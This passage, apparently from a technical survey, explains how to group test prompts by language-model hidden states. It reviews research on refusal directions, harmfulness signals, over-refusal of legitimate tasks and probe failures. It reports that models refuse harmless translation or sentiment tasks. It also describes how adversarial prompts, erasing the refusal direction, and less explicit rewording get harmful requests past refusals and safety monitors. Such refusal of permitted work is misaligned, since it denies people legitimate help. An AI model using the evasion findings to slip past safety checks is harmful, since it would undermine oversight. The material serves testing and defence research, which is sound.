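A tester has to pick a layer before measuring any distance. The middle layers are a sensible starting point because paraphrases are most similar there in most of the models that researchers have compared. Each layer adds to the running vector, and *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that this makes the vectors grow rapidly in length. Distances from different layers are therefore hard to compare, and a threshold that works at layer 10 may be far too strict at layer 30. Dividing each distance by the average vector length at its layer largely solves this. Von Strauss found that distances adjusted this way stay roughly stable with depth.

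Which tokens to use depends on what the classes are for. The last token's hidden state is a natural choice for predicting behavior, because the reply starts from it. Acevedo and colleagues found that averaging over many tokens worked better for matching translations, and it is probably also better for grouping by topic. But an average can dilute a short, decisive phrase. In a prompt of 500 tokens, each token's vector makes up only 0.2% of the average, although later tokens may also reflect the phrase.

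The tester also needs a distance measure, usually cosine similarity or Euclidean (straight-line) distance. If every vector has length 1, the two are interchangeable, because the Euclidean distance is then √(2 − 2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between the vectors. Otherwise, Euclidean distance also reflects differences in length. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that the vectors' direction drives behavior, not their length, which favors cosine similarity.

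A few oversized dimensions can dominate cosine similarity. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) score 0.9999, but without the first number they would score 0. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) showed in nineteen models that turn text into vectors that such dimensions cause the gap between cosine similarity and measures based on ranks. One remedy is to standardize each dimension before comparing vectors, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

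### Reducing dimensions and counting clusters

Researchers often reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions before clustering them. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most and discards the rest. This makes clustering faster and removes some noise, but it may remove information that affects the reply.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) shows how much a model can depend on the discarded part. In GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, 2 of the 768 dimensions found by PCA held 90% of the variance at one layer. Salfati ran the model on shortened vectors and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

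| Dimensions kept | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Losing 0.1% of the variance tripled the perplexity. In Mistral 7B, whose size is more typical of models used in testing research, the 128 directions with the most variance overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best predicted the final layer's output.

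PCA may still preserve clusters despite these results, because telling groups of prompts apart requires less precise vectors than generating text does. Guda found that the direction that determines the next token lies almost at right angles to the directions with the most variance, especially when the prompts are diverse, so PCA could drop the information that separates a refusal from an answer. But Guda also found that some high-variance directions grouped prompts with related meanings, and that disturbing them changed the output immediately. PCA is therefore safer for grouping prompts by topic than for predicting what the model will do. A tester can check whether PCA has distorted the clusters by repeating the clustering with more dimensions.

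If there are too few clusters, each class mixes prompts that the model handles differently. Adding clusters can separate these prompts, but the tester then needs more tests and has less evidence about each class, until at the extreme every prompt is its own class again.

Some researchers choose the number of clusters by looking at outcomes. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) reduced hidden states to 100 dimensions, ran k-means and chose the number of clusters that brought the rate of false answers in each cluster closest to 0% or 100%. This is a reasonable way to tune the method, but it can favor clusters that are too small, because any cluster with a single member has a rate of 0% or 100%. The resulting rates also aren't evidence that the method works, since the number of clusters was chosen to produce them. The clusters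 have to be tested on new prompts to find out whether they predict false answers.

### Unsupervised groups and learned directions

Clustering is unsupervised, so it uses no labels and groups prompts by whatever differs most between them. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the risk of this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They made two prompts from each movie review in a set, one with the review described as positive and the other with it described as negative. They then used k-means to sort the reviews into two clusters based on the hidden states of each pair.

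The clusters normally matched the reviews' real sentiment well. But when the researchers randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of the prompts, the clusters followed the added word, and their accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA failed in the same way. Similarly, when the prompt mentioned what a character named Alice thought of the review, the clusters followed Alice's opinion. A chart of the hidden states showed that the real sentiment was still there, but less prominent. Test suites can easily contain similar distractions, such as a signature or a formatting habit that half of the prompts share.

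The alternative is to learn a direction from labeled prompts, such as refused and accepted requests, and group prompts by their scores along it, using fixed cut points. With a cut at 1, the prompts at 0 and 0.6 share a class and the one at 1.2 is in another. These are true classes, and adding more prompts doesn't move the border between them. The tester can also do something like boundary value analysis by looking for prompts just on either side of the cut.

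Learned directions generally work better when the tester knows what to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, reports that PCA usually lags behind simple methods that use labels. But labels take work to collect, and a direction separates prompts only by the labeled property, or by something that accompanies it. If all the refused examples are short, the direction may partly measure length. Clustering may still reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to label.

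### When closeness guarantees the same output

Whatever the method, a tester who groups nearby prompts is betting that the model treats them alike. Mathematics offers a guarantee of this kind for functions that have a sensitivity constant, also known as a Lipschitz constant:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here x and y are two inputs, d(x, y) is the distance between them, f is the output and L is the constant. If L is 2 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, the outputs differ by at most 0.02.

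*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that no constant L holds for self-attention across all possible vectors, because the sensitivity grows without limit as the vectors get longer. Such a constant does exist within a bounded region, and real prompts stay in one. But it has to cover the worst case in that region, so it may be too large to guarantee anything useful about typical prompts.

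Even a small L guarantees only that the scores are similar, and the model turns scores into a choice of token. Suppose that "I", the start of a refusal, scores 0.5 more than "You", the start of an answer, and that this gap changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Any hidden state less than 0.25 away then has the same top token. If the gap is only 0.01, the safe distance shrinks to 0.005. In general, the top token can't change as long as

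d(x, y) < gap / L

where the gap is the difference between the two highest scores and L is the largest sensitivity of the top token's lead over any other token. The safe distance therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and no single threshold is right for all of them. Near a decision border, where two tokens score almost the same, an arbitrarily small distance can change the reply.

Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which rounding alone changed a model's reply. On one computer setup, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, with the same prompt and the same text so far, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The model always picked the most probable token, so the two replies differed from that word on.

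Such splits can affect test results. The researchers ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. On a set of competition math problems, the accuracy of one model that writes long chains of reasoning had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. For two ordinary chat models, it was just under 2 points. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation on these problems.

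Chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which makes the border less sharp. A change from 49.75% to 46.64% makes "know" only slightly less likely to be picked. Classes based on closeness should therefore predict refusal rates better than they predict single replies. Small differences can still add up over a long reply, since each token affects the ones after it.

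The guarantee also assumes that x contains everything the output depends on, but a tester usually compares the hidden states of one token at one layer. Later layers also use the hidden states of the other tokens, so two prompts can be close at the measured position and still get different replies.

### Whether paraphrases converge or spread

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, applied a local version of this bound to prompts with the same meaning. They start from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line. For two versions of a prompt, it gives

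|change in log probability| ≤ |gradient| × |distance between hidden states|, approximately

The log probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a particular next token, here usually the correct answer. The gradient measures how quickly this value changes as the hidden state moves, so its length replaces L. The formula is reliable only when the distance is small, because a straight line can be a poor approximation over larger distances.

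They then measured both factors in eleven models with at most 4 billion parameters. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and put every question into 12 templates, such as "Please answer the following question". In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between versions of the same question grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but too slowly to offset the growing distance, and the bound rose in every model.

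Liu and Chu conclude that language models disperse prompts with the same meaning. They contrast this with an image classifier, in which pictures of the same kind of object mostly moved closer together until the final stage. This appears to contradict the finding that paraphrases converge in the middle layers.

Much of the conflict comes from how the studies measure distance. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled all vectors to length 1. They can't have done so for the language models, because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 therefore partly reflects the growth in vector length, which moves all prompts apart regardless of their meaning.

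The convergence studies also compared paraphrases with unrelated sentences. Acevedo and colleagues ranked neighbors, and Wu and colleagues subtracted the similarity of mismatched pairs. Liu and Chu's main measurements don't include such a comparison. Suppose the distance between paraphrases grows from 1 to 70 while the distance between unrelated prompts grows from 2 to 280. The paraphrases are farther apart, but the ratio of the two distances has halved, from 1/2 to 1/4, so a clustering algorithm would group the paraphrases more easily.

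Their templates also aren't perfect paraphrases. Some include an instruction to reply with A, B, C or D, while others leave the form of the answer open. Some end with "Answer:" and others with the last answer option. These differences change which next token is likely, and the hidden state at the last token should reflect this.

Still, the distances matter for the model's behavior. In another experiment, Liu and Chu replaced the hidden state of one version of a prompt with that of another version at a chosen layer, and let the model continue from there. For Qwen1.5-4B on one dataset, the log probability of the correct answer originally differed between versions by an average of 2.49, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the network lowered this difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73,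 a factor of about 2. The difference didn't disappear, presumably because the later layers still drew on the original hidden states of other tokens.

Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also tended to score higher on a conventional measure of prompt sensitivity. This measure counts how often two templates lead to one right and one wrong answer on the same question.

In the study, typos usually moved the hidden states further than extra spaces or punctuation did, probably because a misspelled word breaks into different tokens. Replacing words with synonyms moved them least. Clustering may therefore separate a prompt from its misspelled copy while keeping it with a paraphrase. In nine of the eleven models, the template explained much more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. If a test suite mixes templates, clustering may group its prompts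 by template instead of by request.

Paraphrases can therefore converge and still be spread out. They come together in relative distance, which clustering depends on, but whether they are guaranteed to produce the same output depends on their absolute distance and on how close the model is to a decision border.

### Measuring how well classes track behavior

Because closeness guarantees so little, a tester has to measure whether the classes predict outcomes. A natural measure is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between classes:

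share = Σ n_c (p_c − p)² / [N × p × (1 − p)]

N is the number of prompts and p is the overall rate of some outcome, such as refusal. Class c has n_c prompts and an outcome rate of p_c. The share is 0 if every class has the same rate and 1 if the outcome occurs for either all or none of the prompts in each class.

Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 prompts. The denominator is 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16. The table compares two ways of dividing the prompts.

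| Class sizes | Refusals in each | Refusal rates | Sum over classes | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1 and 19 | 2% and 38% | 50 × 0.18² + 50 × 0.18² = 3.24 | 20% |
| 20 and 80 | 18 and 2 | 90% and 2.5% | 20 × 0.7² + 80 × 0.175² = 12.25 | 77% |

Both partitions separate prompts with high and low refusal rates. But with two classes of 50, the higher refusal rate is only 38%, which is far from both 0% and 100%, so a tester who tries one prompt from that class learns little about the rest. With classes of 20 and 80, one prompt usually represents its class well.

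The share of variance explained rises with the number of classes, even if the classes are meaningless. A random division of N prompts into k classes explains (k − 1)/(N − 1) of the variance on average. For 100 prompts in 20 random classes, this is 19/99, or 19%, almost as much as the two classes of 50 explain. Both the classes and their refusal rates therefore need checking on new prompts.

Randomness in the replies limits how well any partition can predict them. If a model refuses a borderline prompt half the time, no partition can predict each reply. The tester can run every prompt several times, use its refusal rate as the outcome, and measure the share of the variance in those rates that the partition explains.

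When failures are rare, a partition can be very useful even if it explains only a moderate share of the variance. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts fail, and one class consists of 5 of them. The other 5 are scattered among the remaining 995 prompts. This partition explains only about 50% of the variance, but testing any prompt in the small class is certain to find a failure.

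## Whether refusal follows harmfulness, wording or something else

Refusal is a useful test case for grouping prompts by hidden states because testers can usually recognize it and most chatbots are supposed to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. Hidden states at the end of a request seem to reflect mainly whether the request is harmful, while those just before the reply seem to reflect mainly whether the model will refuse. But later experiments found that the internal signal of harm also depends on how explicitly a request is worded, and that the information that leads to refusal differs from model to model.

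### A single direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For every layer and every template token after the request, they averaged the model's hidden states over 128 harmful requests and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. They tested each resulting direction on separate prompts and kept the one that changed refusal most effectively.

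Adding this direction to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Erasing the direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests.

A tester could therefore score prompts along the refusal direction and divide them into classes at a fixed cutoff. But it isn't clear what the prompts in each class would have in common. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and accepted nearly all the harmless ones, so the direction could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or the way people typically phrase harmful requests. To tell these apart, researchers need harmful requests that the models accept or harmless ones that they refuse.

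### Two reading positions, two partitions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected such requests for models from the Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They sorted requests without adversarial wording into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful or harmless and whether the model refused or accepted it.

The researchers formed two reference clusters from requests that the model handled correctly, one of harmful requests it refused and one of harmless requests it accepted. They then checked which cluster the mishandled requests were closer to, both at the last token of the request and at the last template token before the reply.

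| Mishandled requests | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the request, the hidden states group by harmfulness, whether or not the model goes on to refuse. Just before the reply, they group by whether the model will refuse. A tester will therefore get different groups from the same prompts and model, depending on which token position they read.

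The result depends on the exact token position. The longer online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports results, averaged over the middle layers, for the other template tokens and the last few tokens of the request. Both kinds of mishandled requests grouped by harmfulness in all the models only at the very last token of the request.

Comparing the two partitions could help testers find failures. If a prompt is in the harmful class at the end of the request but in the accepted class just before the reply, the model is probably about to answer something it should refuse. The opposite combination suggests an unnecessary refusal. Testers could search a large set of prompts for both combinations without labeling each prompt or generating any replies.

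The same summary gives another possible explanation for the clusters. Both positions may represent harmfulness, but the model may sometimes misjudge it by the time it reaches the last template token. Harmful requests that it misjudged as harmless would then cluster with harmless ones at that position, and the model would accept them, so the table would look the same. To rule this out, the researchers had to change the hidden states and observe the effect.

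### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the hidden states at the end of harmful and harmless requests. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show whether the two directions represent different things.

The researchers needed a situation in which a sign of harm and an urge to refuse would lead to opposite words. They wrapped each request in a sentence about what the user wants and added "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'". Harm now calls for an affirmative word, while "No" resembles a refusal. The slides by Zhao and colleagues give these typical results:

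| The user wants to | Without steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bomb example is the most informative about the refusal direction. Adding that direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If it represented harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly", so it seems to favor negative words. The harmfulness direction can't simply favor affirmative words, because adding it makes the model refuse when it isn't asked that question.

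In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may mainly encode the words that models use to refuse. If so, a class based on the model's internal state just before it replies may consist of prompts that lead to an apology or a "No", which only partly overlap with the prompts it refuses. Testers should check such classes against full replies instead of counting opening words.

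The two directions are also nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, where the cosine between them is about 0.1 (an angle of about 84 degrees). A prompt's representation can therefore change a lot along one direction while hardly changing along the other. The directions are still slightly related, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine nearer 0.01.

An attempt to repeat the steering result had mixed success. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added a harm direction in a similar test and changed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But when a stricter version compared the harm direction with random directions of equal strength, the harm direction changed none of Llama's answers and slightly favored the answer "safe". The evidence that the direction controls judgments of harm is therefore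 stronger for some models than for others.

### A detector built on the harmfulness clusters

If the hidden states at the end of a request reflect its harmfulness even when the model accepts it, they should reveal dangerous requests that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by which of two clusters its hidden state is closer to. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to recognize unsafe text.

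The largest reported difference between Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 was on harmful requests that used persuasive arguments and had got past Qwen2's refusal training. Latent Guard classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Because all of these requests were harmful, a detector that flagged every prompt would have scored 100%. But Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so its higher score didn't come just from flagging more prompts.

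One pair of clusters may not cover every kind of harm equally well. The researchers found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A harmfulness direction computed mostly from requests about weapons might therefore work less well for requests about fraud. A tester can check this by measuring the detector's accuracy for each category in the specification.

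### How the two signals come apart

The separation between harmfulness and refusal also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The cosine between the two directions peaked around layer 12 and then fell, with the lowest values between layers 20 and 28. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern.

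Choosing a layer is therefore a compromise. The middle layers are usually best for matching paraphrases, but around layer 12 of this Llama model, a tester would have trouble distinguishing a harmful request from one the model is about to refuse. Part of the overlap may come from the method, because both directions come from comparing the same two sets of prompts, only at different positions, so any general difference between the sets could affect both.

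Chua and colleagues then used the directions to study adversarial prompts, which people write to get a model to comply with a harmful request. They compared successful prompts of three types at layer 27, where the directions are well separated:

- One type lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high.
- Another lowered the harm signal, but the refusal signal was high.
- The third lowered both, so that its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

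Only the first type fits the simple account that the model represents the harm but doesn't refuse. Latent Guard should catch these prompts but would probably miss many of the others, because their harm signal at the end of the request is low. The second type is also a problem for classes based on refusal, because the model complied even though its internal signal pointed toward refusal.

The signals changed again once the model started to reply. The researchers computed new harm and refusal directions from hidden states averaged over the first 32 tokens of replies to harmful and harmless prompts. For each type of adversarial prompt, they measured the signals at the token in the replies where they peaked. Both signals were about as strong for the first two types as in ordinary harmful replies. They were weaker for the third type, though still distinct from those in harmless replies. A tester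 could use these hidden states to catch prompts that looked harmless before the reply, but would have to generate at least part of a reply for every prompt.

This gap between the signals seems to affect behavior. Chua and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B so that both signals would rise together on harmful requests, in prompts as well as replies. The average success rate of the attacks they tested fell by a factor of 4.67. But part of the training taught the model explicit refusals, so linking the two signals may not explain the whole improvement.

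### Unnecessary refusals cluster by task

Over-refusal occurs when a model declines a legitimate task, often because the text contains something alarming. For example, a model might refuse to classify the sentiment of "How to kill a person?", even though the task calls only for a label such as "negative". In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied such cases in Llama-3.1-8B. Their main set contains 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, along with 75 correct refusals and 157 harmless prompts that the model answered.

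The prompts' hidden states at the final token formed clusters by task, most clearly at layer 12, where the silhouette score was 0.45. Grouping the prompts within each task by the model's behavior gave a score of at most 0.17, in a later layer. The wrongly refused prompts lay inside the task clusters, among prompts that the model had answered.

This appears to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless but refused requests are closer to refused harmful ones just before the reply. Both studies read the vectors at the end of the whole prompt, so the token position probably doesn't explain the difference. But Maskey and colleagues looked at how the vectors for all the prompts were arranged, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared distances to just two reference clusters.

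Both results can be true of the same vectors. Suppose the horizontal axis represents the task and the vertical axis the tendency to refuse. Translation prompts lie at (0, 0) if the model accepts them and (0, 3) if it refuses them, and sentiment prompts lie at (10, 0) and (10, 3). The average of the accepted prompts is (5, 0), and suppose refused harmful prompts average (5, 4). A refused translation prompt is then closer to the refused harmful average (5.1) than to the accepted one (5.8), as in the study by Zhao and colleagues. But the same prompt is only 3 from an accepted translation prompt and 10 from a refused sentiment prompt, so a clustering algorithm would group the prompts by task.

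The choice of layers may also contribute to the difference. Zhao and colleagues averaged their comparison of token positions over the middle layers, while task clusters in Llama-3.1-8B are clearest at layer 12. Chua and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal directions closest together at about the same layer. A tester looking for unnecessary refusals should therefore also try later layers, and compare prompts within one task at a time.

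The task clusters in this study may look unusually strong because all prompts for a task share an instruction such as "Translate the following sentence". A probe could identify the task with 80% accuracy from the first layer, where the hidden states still mostly reflect individual words. But the task does affect refusal. In a larger set of 3,725 prompts covering twelve tasks, the model refused the same text under some instructions but not others, so equivalence classes that ignored the instruction would mix prompts the model refuses with prompts it doesn't.

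Unnecessary refusals also differ from correct ones in their direction in the model's representations. Maskey and colleagues subtracted the average representation of harmless prompts the model answered from that of harmless prompts it refused, and compared the result with the direction for refusals of harmful prompts. The cosine similarity was 0.41 at layer 17, so the two directions overlap only partly. Removing the general refusal direction lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 45 percentage points and unnecessary refusals by 30. Task-dependent steering eliminated the unnecessary refusals in their sample but also reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 35 points. The samples were small, so the exact figures could easily change, but they suggest that "refused" is too broad a class for testing.

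### What feeds the decision

Knowing that a position reflects refusal doesn't tell us which properties of a request led to it. Reblitz-Richardson studied this in four models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using a template token near the start of the reply. For a measure of how many dimensions the hidden states effectively use there, he took the participation ratio:

effective dimensions = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

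Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. If four components each have a variance of 1 and the rest have none, the ratio is 16/4 = 4. If one has a variance of 9, another has a variance of 1 and the rest have none, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along one direction.

The ratio at the decision position was between 8 and 15 in all four models, although each hidden state contains thousands of numbers. At tokens within the text, it was above 33 in the three models for which it was reported. Clusters just before the reply may therefore look tidy because few properties vary there, and prompts that differ in many ways can be close together. Similarity scores also need a different baseline at this position, since Reblitz-Richardson estimates that unrelated directions in OLMo-3-7B can reach a cosine of about 0.4 there by chance.

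To find out what influences the decision, he ran an experiment on OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. He formed 42 pairs of matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgments. He copied internal states from one request in each pair to the other and measured how far the result moved along the refusal direction. He compared copying only certain directions with copying everything to see how much of the full effect those directions could reproduce.

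He first copied directions related to the moral content of a text, which he had computed from moral stories, fables and ethical scenarios. Copying one direction reproduced 3% of the full effect on refusal, copying three reproduced 27%, and copying sixteen reproduced 24%. Copying more of these directions had a growing effect on the model's moral judgment, meaning whether it was about to express approval or disapproval. Three directions reproduced 46% of the full effect on moral judgment, and sixteen reproduced 66%.

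The harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, at least as much as all sixteen moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm signal and only a little on the broader moral information in the model. If so, two requests that are morally very different could belong to the same refusal class for testing if their harm signals are similar.

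The experiment leaves much of the decision unexplained, however. The harm direction reproduces 33% of the effect, and most of the rest also lies outside the moral directions. The sample is too small to establish that refusal and moral judgment respond differently, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The experiment also measured movement along the refusal direction instead of actual refusals, because OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests in one set.

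The other models gave different results. The table shows the effective dimensions at the decision position and how much of the effect on refusal each set of directions reproduced.

| Model | Effective dimensions | Moral directions | Harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | 24% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 54% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 85% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8 | not measured | not measured |

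In Llama, moral information accounts for most of the effect on refusal and about as much of the effect on moral judgment (79%). Qwen seems to use more than the single harm signal, but its result comes from only 19 pairs and doesn't show how much more. A tester therefore can't assume that a property that predicts refusal in one model will predict it in another, even when the models are about the same size.

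GPT-OSS-20B writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. During this reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with moral content unrelated to harm. This is only a correlation, since Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the copying experiment on this model. He found that different reasoning could change the model's decision from refusing to complying or the reverse. When the reasoning started by treating a harmless request as harmful, the model refused in all 7 cases. A tester who classifies prompts for such models using hidden states from before the reasoning may put some in the wrong class, and may have to use hidden states from after the reasoning ends.

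### Trigger words and instruction patterns

All of these harm signals come from comparing sets of harmful and harmless prompts, which usually differ in style as well as content, so a direction or probe could pick up the style instead. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families.

They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the last token's hidden state in the last layer. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets, but they report that it fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. In their detailed results, the probes failed mainly on harmful prompts, where accuracy dropped by 56 to 99 points, compared with 4 to 21 points on harmless ones.

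Some probes detected almost none of the new harmful prompts, which is far worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in form. If the harmful prompts are questions and the harmless ones are commands, a probe can do well in training by separating questions from commands, and it will then classify harmful commands as harmless.

The researchers ran several controls to identify what the probes had learned. They had GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of harmful prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the originals still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions so that they no longer followed the usual pattern of harmful instructions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless.

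Individual words also affected the probes' results. On XSTest, a set that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts as harmful. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, so high accuracy there doesn't require information about meaning.

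Reading a different layer didn't solve the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe's accuracy on unfamiliar harmful prompts was 23% in the first layer, 32% in the middle and 42% in the last. The middle layer was best in the other two models the researchers checked, but its accuracy was still below 50%.

Despite these failures, the models may still have information about harm. Three of them, when asked directly whether prompts were safe, answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. In the probes' training data, harm and style separated the two groups equally well, so a probe could fit the data by detecting style instead of harm. Better data might therefore produce better probes from the same hidden states.

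The objection applies less directly to Zhao and colleagues, whose comparison included harmless requests that the models had refused. Such requests often contain alarming words, yet their representations at the end of the request were closer to those of accepted harmless requests. A detector that relied only on trigger words should have put them in the harmful cluster. But the two reference clusters, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, could still differ in style.

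### Harm signals and explicit wording

A more direct test is to change a request's wording while keeping the user's intention fixed. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) compared versions of 647 harmful requests that state their aim more or less explicitly. Language models wrote the new versions and checked that the intention stayed the same, and two people reviewed a sample. Karne measured the harm signal at the last token of each request in Gemma-4-31B, a larger model than most studied in this area.

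The harm signal is measured in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Among requests the model refused, the average signal rose from 3.1 in the least explicit versions to 4.9 in the most explicit ones. Among requests it answered, the average stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 at every level of explicitness. The harmful requests that the model answered were therefore slightly closer to ordinary prompts than to the harmful requests it refused, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found.

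This wasn't just because the model refused the worst requests. For 344 requests, it refused the most explicit version but answered a less explicit one, and the harm signal was 3.8 standard deviations lower in the version it answered. In these cases the model seems to have underestimated the harm by the end of the request, which matches the alternative explanation for the clusters just before the reply.

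Latent Guard, which Karne rebuilt and set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts, had the same weakness. On the least explicit versions, it caught 66% of the requests the model refused but only 24% of those the model answered. The detector and the model tend to fail on the same requests, so a tester using harmfulness clusters to look for missed refusals would overlook many of them.

The signal still reflects more than the style of one dataset. Karne computed the clusters from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then tested them on requests from other sources. The least explicit versions of the harmful requests scored higher than an ordinary prompt 83% of the time, and the most explicit versions did so 98% of the time. The signal transferred much better than Wang and colleagues found, perhaps because Karne's 200 prompts came from a more varied collection. It can rank prompts reasonably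 well even when a fixed cutoff misses many of the cases that matter most.

### What steering can establish

Steering experiments show that a direction affects the output, but they don't establish what the direction represents. Karne demonstrated this problem using Qwen3Guard, a language model that serves as a safety classifier. He computed an explicitness direction from the least and most explicit versions of the requests, then added it while the classifier processed other requests, without changing their text.

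Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the harmful requests in this test, all of which the chat model had answered. Adding the explicitness direction at full strength raised the share to 100%, while adding a random direction of the same length left it at 26%. The explicitness direction overlaps with the harm direction, but it still raised the share to 85% after Karne removed the overlapping part. What remained could still carry information about harm, since a model may represent harm along more than one direction.

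As a further control that avoids this problem, Karne computed an explicitness direction from differently worded versions of 450 harmless prompts, so it contained no difference between harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction raised the share to 96%, which shows that a direction about wording can change whether a model classifies a request as harmful.

In the reply inversion test, a harmfulness direction that changes the answer from "No" to "Certainly" may therefore represent harm, explicit wording or a mixture of both. The test gives good evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, which was its main purpose, but it can't separate harm from wording. That would require running the same test on the chat models themselves, using an explicitness direction derived from harmless prompts.

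Testers can reduce the problem by varying the form and wording of both the harmful and the harmless prompts from which they compute a direction. If both groups include questions and commands, explicit and indirect requests, and prompts with and without alarming words, none of these features separates the groups, so the direction depends more on harm. Testers can then check the direction on pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread", which should fall in different classes despite their shared structure.

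## Translated requests that end up in a different class

Translation is a natural test of classes based on meaning, because a request and its translation have the same meaning and a specification normally requires the same response to both. Language models often respond differently. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but carry it out in Tajik, or answer a reading question correctly in English but incorrectly in Italian. The hidden states of translations generally converge in the middle layers, but hidden states still reflect some of these differences in response.

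### Refusal in fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate. They gave open-weight chat models 572 harmful prompts in each language, translated the replies back into English, and used WildGuard, a model trained to judge safety, to classify each reply as a refusal or not.

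Safety-aligned languages are those in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests. The researchers found that the refusal directions of these languages were roughly parallel, and that a direction computed from one language also controlled refusal in the others. They concluded that models represent refusal in much the same way across these languages.

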